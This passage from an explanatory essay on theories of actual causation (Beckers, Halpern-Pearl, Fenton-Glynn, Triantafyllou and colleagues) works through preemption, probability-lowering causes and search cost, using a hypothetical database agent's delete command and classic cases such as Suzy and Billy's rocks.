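Both approaches count the skip as a cause, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose the agent takes a backup and runs the broad command, and the command misses the table. The backup raised the records' chance of survival from 0.62 to 0.962, so a simple comparison of chances that doesn't require a rise by a large factor counts it as a cause of their survival. But the backup was never used. Without it, the command would still have missed the table and the records would still have survived. In hindsight, then, their survival did not depend on the backup, which seems the better answer.

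Comparing the chances at step 1 can't show whether the outcome depended on the event, because it ignores everything that happened afterwards. It is more useful for judging whether the agent took a sensible precaution, which the agent did, regardless of what the command later affected.

### Equations with several possible outputs

A hindsight question normally requires hidden noise terms. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, does without them by letting an equation give several possible values instead of one. The database example then looks like this:

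- B is 0 or 1
- C is 0 or 1
- H is 0 or 1, whichever command the agent runs
- L = 0 if H = 0; L = 1 if H = 1 and B = 0; L is 0 or 1 if H = 1 and B = 1

Beckers adds a rule for working out what would have happened in a particular run. A mechanism keeps its actual output if its inputs stay the same, but if they change, it could produce any output the equation allows for the new inputs.

In the recorded run, setting B to 1 leaves the inputs to H unchanged, so the hit still occurs. The inputs to L do change, and its equation now allows both values, so the records might or might not have survived. Beckers also gives a version with probabilities, which yields the same 0.9 without assuming any hidden fact about the restore.

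The rule matters even when an intervention changes nothing. Beckers discusses a similar logic by Fausto Barbero, using the example of Alice, who flips a coin that lands heads. In Barbero's logic, intervening to make Alice flip the coin, which she did anyway, means that it might have landed tails. Beckers objects that this describes a new flip, not the one Alice made. Applying Barbero's logic to a failed run would be like running the broad command again and treating the new result as a fact about the original run.

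Changing the command is less straightforward because the answer depends on the noise model. Setting C to 0 changes the input to H, so the model draws the hit afresh with probability 0.1, and the records survive with probability 0.9. This answer assumes that the two commands' unlucky cases are independent. Other models of the same system give 0.8 or 1, so leaving out the noise means assuming independence by default. Beckers acknowledges that treating a model's visible variables as all that matter is a very strong assumption that needs careful justification.

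He hopes that these models can offer a middle ground between Pearl and critics such as Dawid and Senn, who doubt that a patient has one definite outcome under a treatment they never received. The models address that doubt, because in them an untreated patient might or might not have recovered with treatment. They do less to address Dawid's complaint about untestable assumptions, since the 0.9 for the narrow command is as hard to check as before.

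### "Would have" and "might have"

When equations have several possible outputs, an outcome can depend on an event in a strict or a weaker sense. The strict sense requires that the outcome would certainly have been different without the event. In the recorded run, only the hit meets this standard. The weaker sense requires only that the outcome might have been different, so the skip and the broad command also qualify.

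*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) bases its definition of actual causation on the weaker reading. Beckers regards a cause as something that gives a degree of control over its effect, which requires only that changing the cause might change the effect. He also thinks that people make causal claims largely to tell one another how things are connected. A claim of dependence provides this information even on the weaker reading because, as he proves, it can be true only if a path of arrows leads from one variable to the other in the model's diagram.

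Under the weaker reading, an outcome can depend on a great many events. In one of Beckers's examples, a patient receives the default treatment and does not recover. Another treatment is also sometimes effective, so the patient might have recovered with it. The failure to recover therefore depends on the choice of treatment, even if the other treatment is no better.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose the broad command has a long and a short spelling, and either one hits the table with probability 0.5. The agent uses the short one and hits. If the model has an arrow from the spelling to the hit, changing the spelling triggers a fresh draw, and the command might have missed. The loss would then depend on the spelling, which is absurd. Comparing chances works better here, because the chance is 0.5 with both spellings.

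An investigator can fix this by deleting the arrow from the spelling to the hit, so that changing the spelling leaves the hit as it was. But Beckers shows that an investigator can't tell even from exhaustive experiments whether such an arrow belongs in the model. Trying each spelling a thousand times would produce the same pattern of results either way, so the investigator has to know how the system processes the command. The weaker reading also accepts some events that made the outcome less likely, such as a narrow command that happens to hit when a broad one might have missed.

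### Two rocks and a bottle

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and each throw has an independent 0.9 chance of being on target. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks the bottle. The chance that at least one throw is on target is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, so Billy's throw raises the chance that the bottle breaks from 0.9 to 0.99. But his throw does not cause the bottle to break, because Suzy's rock has already broken it when his arrives.

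Billy's and Suzy's throws made the same difference to the chance of a broken bottle, so comparing chances at the time of the throws can't separate them. Lewis requires a cause to raise the chance by a large factor. This excludes Billy's throw, which raised it from 0.9 to 0.99, a factor of only 1.1, but it excludes Suzy's as well. It also wouldn't exclude Billy's throw in every case. Schaffer notes that the factor can be as large as we like if the real cause was unlikely to work and the other event was likely to. If Suzy's chance of hitting were 0.01, Billy's throw would raise the chance of a broken bottle to 0.901, about ninetyfold. But if her rock still got there first, his throw wouldn't have caused the bottle to break.

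The test works better with hindsight. Without Billy's throw, Suzy's rock would still have hit just as it did, so the bottle's breaking did not depend on his throw. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have had a 0.1 chance of missing, so the bottle might have survived. On Beckers's weaker reading, only Suzy's throw is a cause.

But the result for Suzy's throw depends on what we know about Billy's rock. If a video shows his rock flying through the spot where the bottle had stood, the model should include the fact that it was on target. That fact does not depend on Suzy, so it still holds when we remove her throw, and the bottle breaks anyway. The table covers this possibility only in its last row, where both throws are certain to hit.

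| Event | Chance of the outcome without the event | Chance with it | Certainly different without it? | Possibly different without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the backup in the recorded run | 0.038 | 0.38 | No | Yes |
| Running the broad command in that run | 0.1 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Hitting the table in that run | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Taking a backup, then missing the table (records survive) | 0.62 | 0.962 | No | No |
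| Suzy's throw | 0.9 | 0.99 | No | Yes |
| Billy's throw | 0.9 | 0.99 | No | No |
| Suzy's throw when both are certain to hit | 1 | 1 | No | No |

### Can a theory of chances be saved?

Peter Menzies raised the problem of idle backups against Lewis in *Probabilistic Causation and Causal Processes* (1989). Schaffer illustrates it with a version of the Kennedy assassination in which Hoover is ready to shoot but holds his fire when he sees that Oswald is about to. Hoover's presence makes Kennedy's death more likely without causing it. Menzies proposed that a cause must normally connect to its effect through an unbroken process, in which each event raises the chance of the next. Hoover never fires, so no such process connects him to the death. The unused database backup does not count as a cause on this proposal either, because no restore ever ran.

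Menzies had withdrawn this account by 1996, though he still thought that probabilistic theories failed only in special cases such as preemption. Hitchcock argues that the problem is more general. Suppose two gunmen shoot at a vase, each with a 0.5 chance of hitting it, so the chance that it shatters is 0.75. One hits and the other misses. The one who misses raises the chance of shattering from 0.5 to 0.75 but does not cause the vase to shatter, and the case involves no preemption.

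Hitchcock compares this with a rope that has a 0.5 chance of breaking when either Gene or Pat pulls on it, and a 0.75 chance when both do. They both pull, and it breaks. The probabilities are the same as for the vase, but it would be odd to insist that only one of them really broke the rope. A theory based only on the chances when people act can't distinguish the two cases.

Hitchcock describes Lewis and the philosopher Paul Humphreys as thinking of causes as contributors to a "probability pool". On this view, each cause adds to the chance of the outcome, and if the outcome happens, there is no further fact about which contribution produced it. This fits the rope example but not the vase example, because after the shots are fired, one bullet hits and the other doesn't.

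The difference could matter in court. Suppose a chemical raises the chance of a birth defect that sometimes occurs without it, and a child whose mother was exposed to the chemical has the defect. American courts ask separately whether the chemical caused this child's defect. If the chances are a basic feature of the world and the pool is the right picture, there may be no fact about whether it did for a court to find.

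Hitchcock considers several ways to rule out the gunman who missed as a cause, including a requirement that a physical process, such as the path of a bullet, link cause and effect. But light and sound from his gun also reached the vase, and explaining why they don't count seems to require the facts about chances that the theory is supposed to explain. The requirement would also exclude a bodyguard who saves someone by stepping in front of a bullet, since no relevant process runs from the bodyguard to the person who survives.

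Another way is to describe the effect more precisely. If Barney smokes, sunbathes and gets skin cancer, his smoking raised his chance of getting *some* cancer but not his chance of getting skin cancer. Similarly, we could describe the exact pattern of the vase's fragments. But the stray shot might have made even that pattern slightly more likely, and we can tell which shot broke the vase without studying the fragments.

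Another reply, which Hall suggests, is to compare the chances shortly before the effect instead of at the time of the cause. By then the stray bullet may have no chance of hitting the vase, in which case the gunman who fired it doesn't count as a cause. He still counts as one if the bullet has some chance of hitting it until the last instant. Hitchcock finds none of these replies fully persuasive, though he doesn't think any is clearly refuted.

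Hall's suggestion works well for the unused backup. Once the command has missed, the records are safe with or without a backup, so the backup makes no difference. The suggestion is harder to apply to the broad command in the recorded run, because shortly before the loss that command has already hit the table. To work out the chance of loss at that moment if the agent had run the narrow command instead, we would need to know whether the narrow command would have hit too. Measuring the chances later therefore brings back the hindsight question we were using chances to avoid.

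In Schaffer's example, Merlin casts a spell with a 0.5 chance of turning the king and the prince into frogs, and Morgana casts one with an independent 0.5 chance of turning the prince and the queen into frogs. The king and the prince become frogs, but the queen doesn't. Morgana's spell raised the prince's chance of becoming a frog from 0.5 to 0.75, but it clearly failed, because it would have changed the queen too. Neither Menzies's repair nor Hall's applies, because there are no intermediate events between spell and effect where the spell's influence could have died out. Describing the effect more precisely doesn't help either, because both spells would change the prince in the same way.

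Investigators can use side effects in the same way. Suppose two cleanup scripts run, and either may fail. The first is meant to delete the customer table and the invoices, and the second is meant to delete the customer table and the activity logs. If the customer table and the invoices are gone but the activity logs remain, the first script caused the loss of the customer table, even though both scripts made that loss more likely.

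Schaffer does not think every case has a hidden answer of this kind. If both spells had targeted only the prince, he would agree with Lewis that there was no further fact about which one worked. In his dissertation, *Causation and the Probabilities of Processes* (1999), he proposed that a cause raises the probability of the process that produced the effect, rather than the probability of the effect itself. Morgana's spell did not make Merlin's any more likely to work, so it was not a cause.

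Beckers's rule can also distinguish the vase case from the rope case if the model includes the intermediate events. If each bullet has its own variable, removing the stray shot doesn't change the other bullet's hit, and the vase still shatters, so the stray shot is not a cause. The rope case has no comparable variable. Removing Pat's pull changes an input to the rope's equation, and the rope might not have broken, so both pulls are causes. But if the investigator leaves the bullets out of the model, the vase case has the same structure as the rope case, and both gunmen count as causes. With a log of only actions and final outcomes, an investigator can therefore mistake a harmless action for a cause.

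### When both throws are certain to hit

If Suzy and Billy never miss, none of these tests counts Suzy's throw as a cause, because the chance that the bottle breaks is 1 whether or not she throws. Lewis's chains of dependence don't help either, because if Suzy's rock had vanished just before reaching the bottle, Billy's rock, already in the air, would have broken it a moment later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about how his theory handled preemption eventually led Lewis to revise it fairly radically.

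Beckers deals with this case by simplifying the model. In the full model, the bottle breaks if Suzy's rock hits it or Billy's does, and Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's hasn't already. Beckers deletes the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle and replaces its influence with uncertainty. The bottle now breaks if Suzy's rock hits and may or may not break if it doesn't, so it might have survived without her throw. On his definition, an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in the original model or in at least one permitted simplification. An arrow may be deleted only if no other path connects the two variables it joined.

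Billy's throw is still not a cause. His rock did not hit the bottle, and it would not have hit if he hadn't thrown it, so removing his throw changes none of the inputs to the bottle's equation.

Saying that the bottle "might" have survived may seem unjustified when the full model guarantees that it would have broken. Beckers replies that we rarely know our model is complete, and that a simpler model that allows more possibilities could be the true one. This defence is reasonable when investigators have inferred the model from limited data, but weaker when they know exactly how the system works. People are just as sure that Suzy broke the bottle when they know that neither rock ever misses. Joseph Halpern and Pearl leave the equations unchanged and hold selected facts fixed, such as the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

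## Holding other events fixed when a backup cause was waiting

When a backup could have brought about the same outcome, Halpern and Pearl hold some facts fixed so that the backup can't do so. They then remove the candidate cause and check whether the outcome still occurs. They published this definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) call it perhaps the most prominent current definition of actual causation, and they use the 2015 version because it is the simplest to state.

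### The modified definition

The 2015 version, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls the "modified" definition, applies to a structural causal model in which every noise term already has a value. An event, or a group of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is an alternative to the event, and a set of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not have occurred if the alternative had replaced the event while those variables kept their actual values.
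3. No smaller part of the candidate meets condition 2.

Let the candidate be X = x, and let W be the set of other variables held fixed at their actual values w. Condition 2 requires that, for some value x′, the outcome does not occur when we set X to x′ and W to w. If W is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test, so any single event that passes the but-for test is an actual cause. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

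For the two throwers who never miss, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, let SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and let BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1; otherwise BS = 0

Suzy and Billy both throw, so BH is 0 and the other four variables are 1. If we set ST to 0 and hold nothing fixed, BH becomes 1 and the bottle shatters anyway. If we also hold BH at its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The same argument for Billy would require holding SH at 0, which isn't allowed because Suzy's rock did hit. As long as she throws, the bottle shatters whatever Billy does, so his throw is not a cause.

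This result depends on having variables for the hits. In a model with only the two throws and the bottle, the single equation is BS = 1 if ST = 1 or BT = 1, and nothing in it distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Under the definition, the two throws together are then a cause, but neither throw is a cause on its own.

### Why the earlier versions changed

The 2001 version let an investigator suppose that other variables had values they did not actually have. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, the investigator could suppose that Billy hadn't thrown. Without a further restriction, Billy's throw would also count as a cause, because the shattering would depend on it if Suzy hadn't thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore required that, with the candidate cause and the supposed changes in place, the outcome still occur even if any of the remaining variables are returned to their actual values. Billy's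 throw fails this test because the bottle doesn't shatter if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and BH is returned to its actual value of 0.

In 2003, Hopkins and Pearl found a case that this requirement didn't handle. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun and B doesn't shoot, but C loads and shoots his. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun caused the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C hadn't. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls that version's limits on contingencies too liberal. The 2005 version requires the outcome to occur even if the investigator makes only some of the supposed changes. If C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun no longer counts as a cause.

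In one later counterexample, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison, and the victim drinks it and survives. Both early versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, because survival would have depended on it if there had been poison. The modified definition doesn't, because it lets an investigator hold the absence of poison fixed but not suppose that there was poison. The antidote is still part of a cause, since it and the assassin's restraint together meet all three conditions. Halpern finds this reasonable but accepts that intuitions may differ.

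Using only actual values also makes the extra requirement unnecessary, because holding variables at their actual values changes nothing while the candidate cause is in place. Halpern proves that the modified definition is the strictest of the three, in that any event that is part of a cause under it is a cause under both earlier versions.

The versions can also disagree about how to share out a joint result. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The verdict depends on how much pollutant was enough to kill them:

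| Amount that was enough | Causes under the modified definition | Causes under the 2001 and 2005 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B, each separately | A and B, each separately |
| 80 kg | A only | A, and also B if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kg |
| 50 kg | A and B together, but neither alone | A and B, each separately |

Halpern thinks the right answer for 80 kilograms is unclear, because the law would typically treat B as having contributed. But it is hard to see why B's status as a cause should depend on amounts A could have dumped but didn't.

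### A cause that makes its effect less likely

These definitions fix the outcome of every chance event before the test begins. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) criticises this line of work for largely avoiding probability. When chance remains in the model, a backup cause creates a new problem, because a cause can make its own effect less likely.

In a variant of the database example with no backup, the agent can either run the broad command or leave the disk alone. If it leaves the disk alone, a scheduled purge runs and destroys the table with probability 0.8. Running the command cancels the purge. In the recorded run, the agent runs the command, the command hits the table, and the records are lost.

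Running the command lowered the chance of a loss from 0.8 to 0.5, but it still caused this loss, because the purge never ran and the command destroyed the table. That doesn't mean the agent made a mistake. If the company banned the command and left the purge in place, it would lose the records in 80 percent of runs instead of 50.

*A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) gives an example with the same structure. Two crime bosses, Corleone and Barzini, each order a gunman to kill a police chief. Corleone's man, Sonny, gets there first. He shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills with probability 0.5. Barzini's man, Turk, has an opportunity only if Sonny doesn't shoot. In that case, Turk shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills with probability 0.9. In the actual sequence of events, Sonny shoots and kills the chief.

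With Corleone's order, the chance of the chief's death was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531. Without it, the chance would have been 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because Turk, the better shot, would probably have fired. Corleone's order caused the death even though it made the death less likely. Barzini's order raised the chance from 0.45 to 0.531, but it did not cause the death, because Turk never fired.

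*Natural-born determinists* (Northcott, 2009) identifies these as the two kinds of counterexample that threaten any account of causes as probability-raisers, and defends such an account against both. Lewis's chains of dependence also give the right result for the purge. The command raised the chance of a hit from 0 to 0.5, and once the purge was cancelled, the hit raised the chance of a loss from 0 to 1. But as noted earlier, relying on chains also means counting some events as causes when they aren't.

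### Fenton-Glynn's extension

The Halpern-Pearl conditions can't simply be applied to probabilities. They require that the outcome would not have occurred under the alternative, and in a chancy world it may only have been less likely. Fenton-Glynn replaces each claim about what would have happened with a comparison of probabilities. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The event and the outcome both occurred.
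2. There is an alternative to the event, and a setting of some other variables, such that with this setting in place:
   - (a) the outcome is more likely with the event than with the alternative;
   - (b) this remains true when any of the remaining variables take their actual values on the side of the comparison that includes the event.
3. The candidate contains nothing that is irrelevant to these probabilities.

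To write condition 2 in symbols, let X = x be the event, x′ the alternative and w′ the setting of the variables W. Let Z′ be any subset of the remaining variables, with actual values z. The condition is then:

P(outcome | do(X = x, W = w′, Z′ = z)) > P(outcome | do(X = x′, W = w′))

Here "do" marks an intervention. The inequality must hold for every choice of Z′, and part (a) is the case where Z′ is empty.

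In the purge variant, we hold fixed the fact that the purge did not run. The remaining variable between the command and the loss is whether the command hit the table, and it did.

| What the investigator holds fixed | Chance of loss with the command | Chance of loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The purge did not run | 0.5 | 0 |
| The purge did not run, and (with the command) the table was hit | 1 | 0 |

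The second row satisfies part (a) and the third satisfies part (b), so running the command caused the loss. Fenton-Glynn treats Corleone's order the same way. If we hold fixed that Turk does not shoot, the chance of death is 0.45 with the order and about 0 without it.

Part (b) is meant to ensure that a complete process connects the event to the outcome. Suppose the agent runs the command, the command misses, and a rare disk fault then destroys the records. Holding the purge at "did not run" still gives a comparison of about 0.5 against nearly 0, so part (a) is satisfied. But when the miss is also held fixed, the command makes a loss no more likely than leaving the disk alone, so it isn't a cause. Fenton-Glynn says such a process "fizzles", a term he takes from Schaffer. Barzini's order also fails part (b). If Sonny hadn't shot, the order would have made the death more likely, but only by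 making Turk more likely to shoot, and Turk didn't shoot.

An earlier paper, *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths* (Twardy and Korb, 2011), proposes a test that uses "soft" interventions, which restore a variable's probability distribution instead of its actual value. In the disk fault case, the test restores the 0.5 chance of a hit and ignores that the command missed, so it counts the command as relevant to the loss. Fenton-Glynn objects with a similar example in which neither gunman shoots and the chief dies of a heart attack. He acknowledges that Twardy and Korb set out to define causal relevance, a broader notion than actual causation, but argues that their test gives the wrong answer even for that.

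### Objections to the extension

Fenton-Glynn builds on the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, so his definition also allows settings that never occurred and therefore counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the prisoner's death. Halpern and Pearl proposed excluding far-fetched settings, and Halpern later tried to do this by ranking situations by how normal they are. Fenton-Glynn thinks this restriction could be adapted to probabilities, but leaves it out because others doubt that it is needed. Allowing only actual values would also solve the problem, and it wouldn't change the verdict on the purge, because the purge didn't run.

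That restriction would not help with the unused backup in the original database example. The backup raised the records' chance of survival from 0.62 to 0.962 before the command missed the table. If the model has only four variables (the backup, the command, the hit and the loss), fixing any of them at its actual value leaves the chance of survival with the backup above 0.62. The definition therefore counts the backup as a cause of the records' survival.

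Adding a variable for whether a restore succeeded corrects this. No restore ran, and with that fact held fixed, the chance of survival is 0.62 with or without the backup.

Schaffer's story of the two spells has no intermediate event to add. The queen's escape shows that Morgana's spell failed, but an intervention sets the queen's condition without treating it as evidence, so we learn nothing about the spell from it. The definition therefore counts Morgana's spell as a cause of the prince turning into a frog.

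The choice of alternative also matters. Fenton-Glynn describes a patient who recovers with probability 0.1 after no medicine, 0.9 after one dose and 0.5 after two. The doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. The definition counts the two doses as a cause because they make recovery more likely than no medicine would, but most people would hesitate to call them one. He therefore suggests stating the alternative in the claim, so that giving two doses *rather than none* caused the recovery but giving two *rather than one* did not. Similarly, suppose an agent runs a narrow delete command that happens to delete the table's records. It may be true that the records were lost because the agent ran that command rather than nothing, and false that they were lost because it ran that command rather than the broad one.

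*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) describes another approach, suggested by Halpern, that avoids comparing probabilities. It moves all the chance in a model into outside variables and puts a probability distribution over them. The deterministic definition then applies to each possible setting of those variables, which gives a probability that the event was a cause. In the purge variant this probability is 1, because with the purge held at "did not run", leaving the disk alone never destroys the table.

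The two approaches can differ when the alternative carries a risk of its own. In the original database run, Halpern's suggestion gives a probability between 0.8 and 1, depending on the noise model, that running the broad command rather than the narrow one caused the loss. Fenton-Glynn's definition simply gives the answer yes, because the broad command hits with probability 0.5 and the narrow one with probability 0.1. His definition has the advantage of needing no assumption about hidden noise, but the answer would still be yes if the narrow command hit with probability 0.49. Rafieioskouei and colleagues prefer his definition for a different reason, arguing that Halpern's suggestion limits what we can say about systems whose own controllable actions are partly random.

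### What may be held fixed

An investigator who holds no other events fixed will miss cases of preemption. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, and if the purge isn't held fixed, leaving the disk alone would have saved the records with probability only 0.2. If the investigator can instead hold events fixed at any values, actual or not, too many things will count as causes, including Billy's throw. Allowing only actual values seems the best compromise, but it needs a justification beyond giving the right answers in examples like Suzy and Billy's.

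Halpern and Pass justify holding other events fixed by considering effects along a single path. Suppose a person's gender affects a loan decision in two ways, through their salary and through how reliable the lender thinks they are. We may regard salary as a legitimate consideration and perceived reliability as an illegitimate one. To find the effect through salary alone, we hold perceived reliability at its actual value and change the person's gender. In the same way, holding the purge at "did not run" isolates the path from the command through the hit to the loss. The path through the cancelled purge made a loss less likely, so including it hides the effect of the path through the hit.

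The true facts that may be held fixed need some restriction. Since Billy threw, it is true that "Billy threw or the bottle stayed intact". If he hadn't thrown and that statement had remained true, the bottle would have stayed intact. In this way, any event could meet condition 2 for any outcome. Halpern and Pass define causation relative to a chosen language for expressing the facts that an investigator may hold fixed. If the language contains only statements that certain variables have certain values, joined by "and", their definition reduces to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

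The model also has to include the facts to be held fixed. If its only variables are the command and the loss, it has no purge to hold fixed, and the command lowers the chance of a loss from 0.8 to 0.5. An investigator whose log leaves out cancelled jobs could therefore conclude that the command did not cause the loss.

Some problems remain even with actual values and a good model. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim's survival depends on the antidote, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause. Yet without the antidote, the victim would have been in no danger. Halpern excludes this case by arguing that a world with poison and no antidote contradicts the story and is too abnormal to consider. Beckers and Vennekens also find problems with switches,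 which change an outcome's route but not whether it occurs, and with early preemption, in which the real cause stops the backup before it starts, as in the purge variant.

### The cost in a long run

Finding the right facts to hold fixed is easy in these examples because there are few to choose from. When an investigator tests the broad command in the original database run, the only variables left besides the loss are the backup and the hit, so there are four possible sets to hold fixed, including the empty one. Each additional variable doubles the number of sets. A 20-step run with one action and one chance result per step has 40 variables apart from the outcome. Testing one action leaves 39 variables, which form about 550 billion possible sets. For a 50-step run, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ sets.

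The time order shortens the search a little. Changing an action can't affect anything before it, so holding earlier variables fixed makes no difference in a deterministic model. For an action at step 41 of 50, only 19 later variables matter, which leaves 524,288 sets to check. For an early action, which may be the one most worth investigating, the reduction is small. The 2001 and 2005 versions require even more checking, because the investigator can leave each yes-or-no variable alone, set it to yes or set it to no, so the number of possibilities triples with each variable.

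Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. This means checking a proposed set of events to hold fixed is quick, but no known method finds a suitable set quickly in every case. Particular models can be much easier. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds the set for the two throwers, which contains only BH, without the investigator suggesting it.

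Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, avoid the exhaustive search by sampling. They randomly choose sets of events to hold fixed and score a candidate cause by the average difference it makes, rather than looking for one set that reveals a dependence. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. In one of their examples, someone drops a match far from a petrol station, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and starts a blaze. A definition that requires only one suitable set treats this person the same as someone who drops a match beside the pump. Because the score has degrees, an investigator can use it to give less weight to such freak circumstances.

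In tests by Urbaniak and colleagues, any larger set that contained a working set also worked, so searching only small sets reduced accuracy only slightly. But they acknowledge that when only a few unusual sets reveal a dependence, sampling can miss it or take as long to find it as checking every set.

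## Judging a decision that later decisions responded to

The careful database agent runs the broad command only when it has a backup. Suppose it takes one, runs the command and hits the table, but the restore fails and the records are lost. It isn't obvious whether taking the backup was a cause of the loss.

If this agent had skipped the backup, it would have run the narrow command, which in the Gumbel-max model would have missed the table with probability 0.8. The records would probably have survived, so by the but-for test the backup probably caused the loss. But if we hold the command fixed at "broad", the records are lost with or without the backup, so the backup seems to have made no difference. The answers differ because only the but-for test lets the agent's later choice respond to the change.

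Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by considering what each agent based its action on. In their multi-agent version of the MDP, every agent has an *information state*, containing whatever its policy uses to choose the next action. For the careful database agent at step 2, this is whether a backup exists. For a card player, it might be the cards in hand and who is winning. The information state is a variable in the causal model, so an investigator can check whether an agent would have had the same information if an earlier action had been different.

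### Two poisonings

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it is already poisoned. In the recorded run, the assassin poisons the water at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

Changing only the first action doesn't save the victim, because the assassin would find the water clean and poison it at the second chance. To save the victim, we have to set both actions to "don't poison". If we apply the but-for test to groups of events, the cause of death is therefore the pair of poisoning the water at the first chance and *not* poisoning it at the second. This is odd, because leaving the water alone did nothing to kill the victim. We have to set the second action only to prevent a poisoning that never took place, and that the assassin would have attempted only if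 the water had been clean.

The Halpern-Pearl definition avoids this problem. It holds the second action at its actual value, "don't poison", and changes the first. The victim then lives, so the first poisoning is a cause on its own.

The Halpern-Pearl definition does less well in another example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or wine. The antidote works only on poison in the same drink, so an assassin sees which drink the bodyguard chose and poisons the other one. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

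The but-for test counts only the assassin's choice as a cause. If the assassin had poisoned the water, the antidote would have neutralised the poison. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water and the victim would still have died. The Halpern-Pearl definition counts both choices as causes. It includes the bodyguard's because the victim lives if we hold the poison fixed in the wine and move the antidote there. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because the bodyguard had no control over whether the victim died.

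Excluding abnormal situations, as Halpern does for the coffee that is poisoned only because it contains an antidote, would leave the death here with no cause. To show that the assassin's choice mattered, we need to consider a situation where the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink, which would be abnormal given what this assassin wants and can see.

### A definition based on what agents knew

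Triantafyllou and colleagues draw a requirement from each example. The first, *counterfactual eligibility*, is that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the run with the proposed changes made. The second, *actual cause-witness minimality*, is that the cause and the contingency must be minimal when taken together. The Halpern-Pearl definition requires only that the cause contain nothing unnecessary, so it allows one complete cause to be the contingency for another.

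Their definition starts with a group of actions that passes the but-for test and divides it into a cause and a contingency. Let A be the actions in the cause and W those in the contingency, with a′ and w′ as their alternatives. The conditions are:

1. All the actions in A and W occurred, and so did the outcome. The outcome would not have occurred under do(A = a′, W = w′), and no smaller group of these actions would have been enough to prevent it.
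2. For every action in A, the agent has the same information state in the compared run as in the actual one.
3. For every action in W, the agent has a different information state in the compared run.

In the example with two chances, the group contains both of the assassin's actions. The assassin has the same information in both runs at the first chance, but at the second chance finds the water poisoned in one run and clean in the other. The first poisoning is therefore the cause, and the second action is part of the contingency.

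In the example with two drinks, changing where the bodyguard puts the antidote saves the victim only if we also fix where the assassin puts the poison. But changing the assassin's choice is enough by itself, so a group containing both choices isn't minimal, and the bodyguard's choice isn't counted as part of the cause.

| Example | But-for test | Halpern-Pearl | Triantafyllou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
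| Two chances to poison the water | Poisoning at the first chance together with not poisoning at the second | Poisoning at the first chance | Poisoning at the first chance |
| Antidote in one drink, poison in the other | Assassin's choice | Assassin's choice; also bodyguard's choice | Assassin's choice |

### Would the verdicts persuade a sceptic?

A good argument supports the verdict on the two chances. The assassin left the water alone in response to finding it already poisoned. In the compared run the water is clean, so the assassin faces a different decision, and blaming the original decision makes little sense. The definition also loses no useful information, because the contingency still shows that the victim needed protection at both chances.

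The case for denying that the bodyguard caused the death is weaker. Suzy had no control over whether the bottle broke either, but most people still call her throw a cause. Someone who accepts Lewis's chains of dependence could add that the death depended on the assassin's choice, which depended on the bodyguard's.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also argue that the assassin put the poison in the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so we shouldn't hold the poison there while moving the antidote. But the Halpern-Pearl definition relies on holding fixed that Billy's rock missed the bottle, which happened only because Suzy's got there first. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't ban such contingencies altogether, because their own treatment of the two chances needs one. Instead, the minimality requirement excludes the bodyguard, and a sceptic might ask why one sufficient cause should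 prevent another event from counting as a cause.

*Why so? or Why no?* (2009) reaches a similar verdict using a different definition of causation. It discusses Shock C, an older philosophical case in which the Halpern-Pearl definition counts the first person's action as a cause of the outcome. The paper's own definition counts only the second person's decision to be mean. This suggests that Triantafyllou and colleagues are not alone in their intuition, but it doesn't prove the intuition right. Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one, and that the most we can do is show that it is useful.

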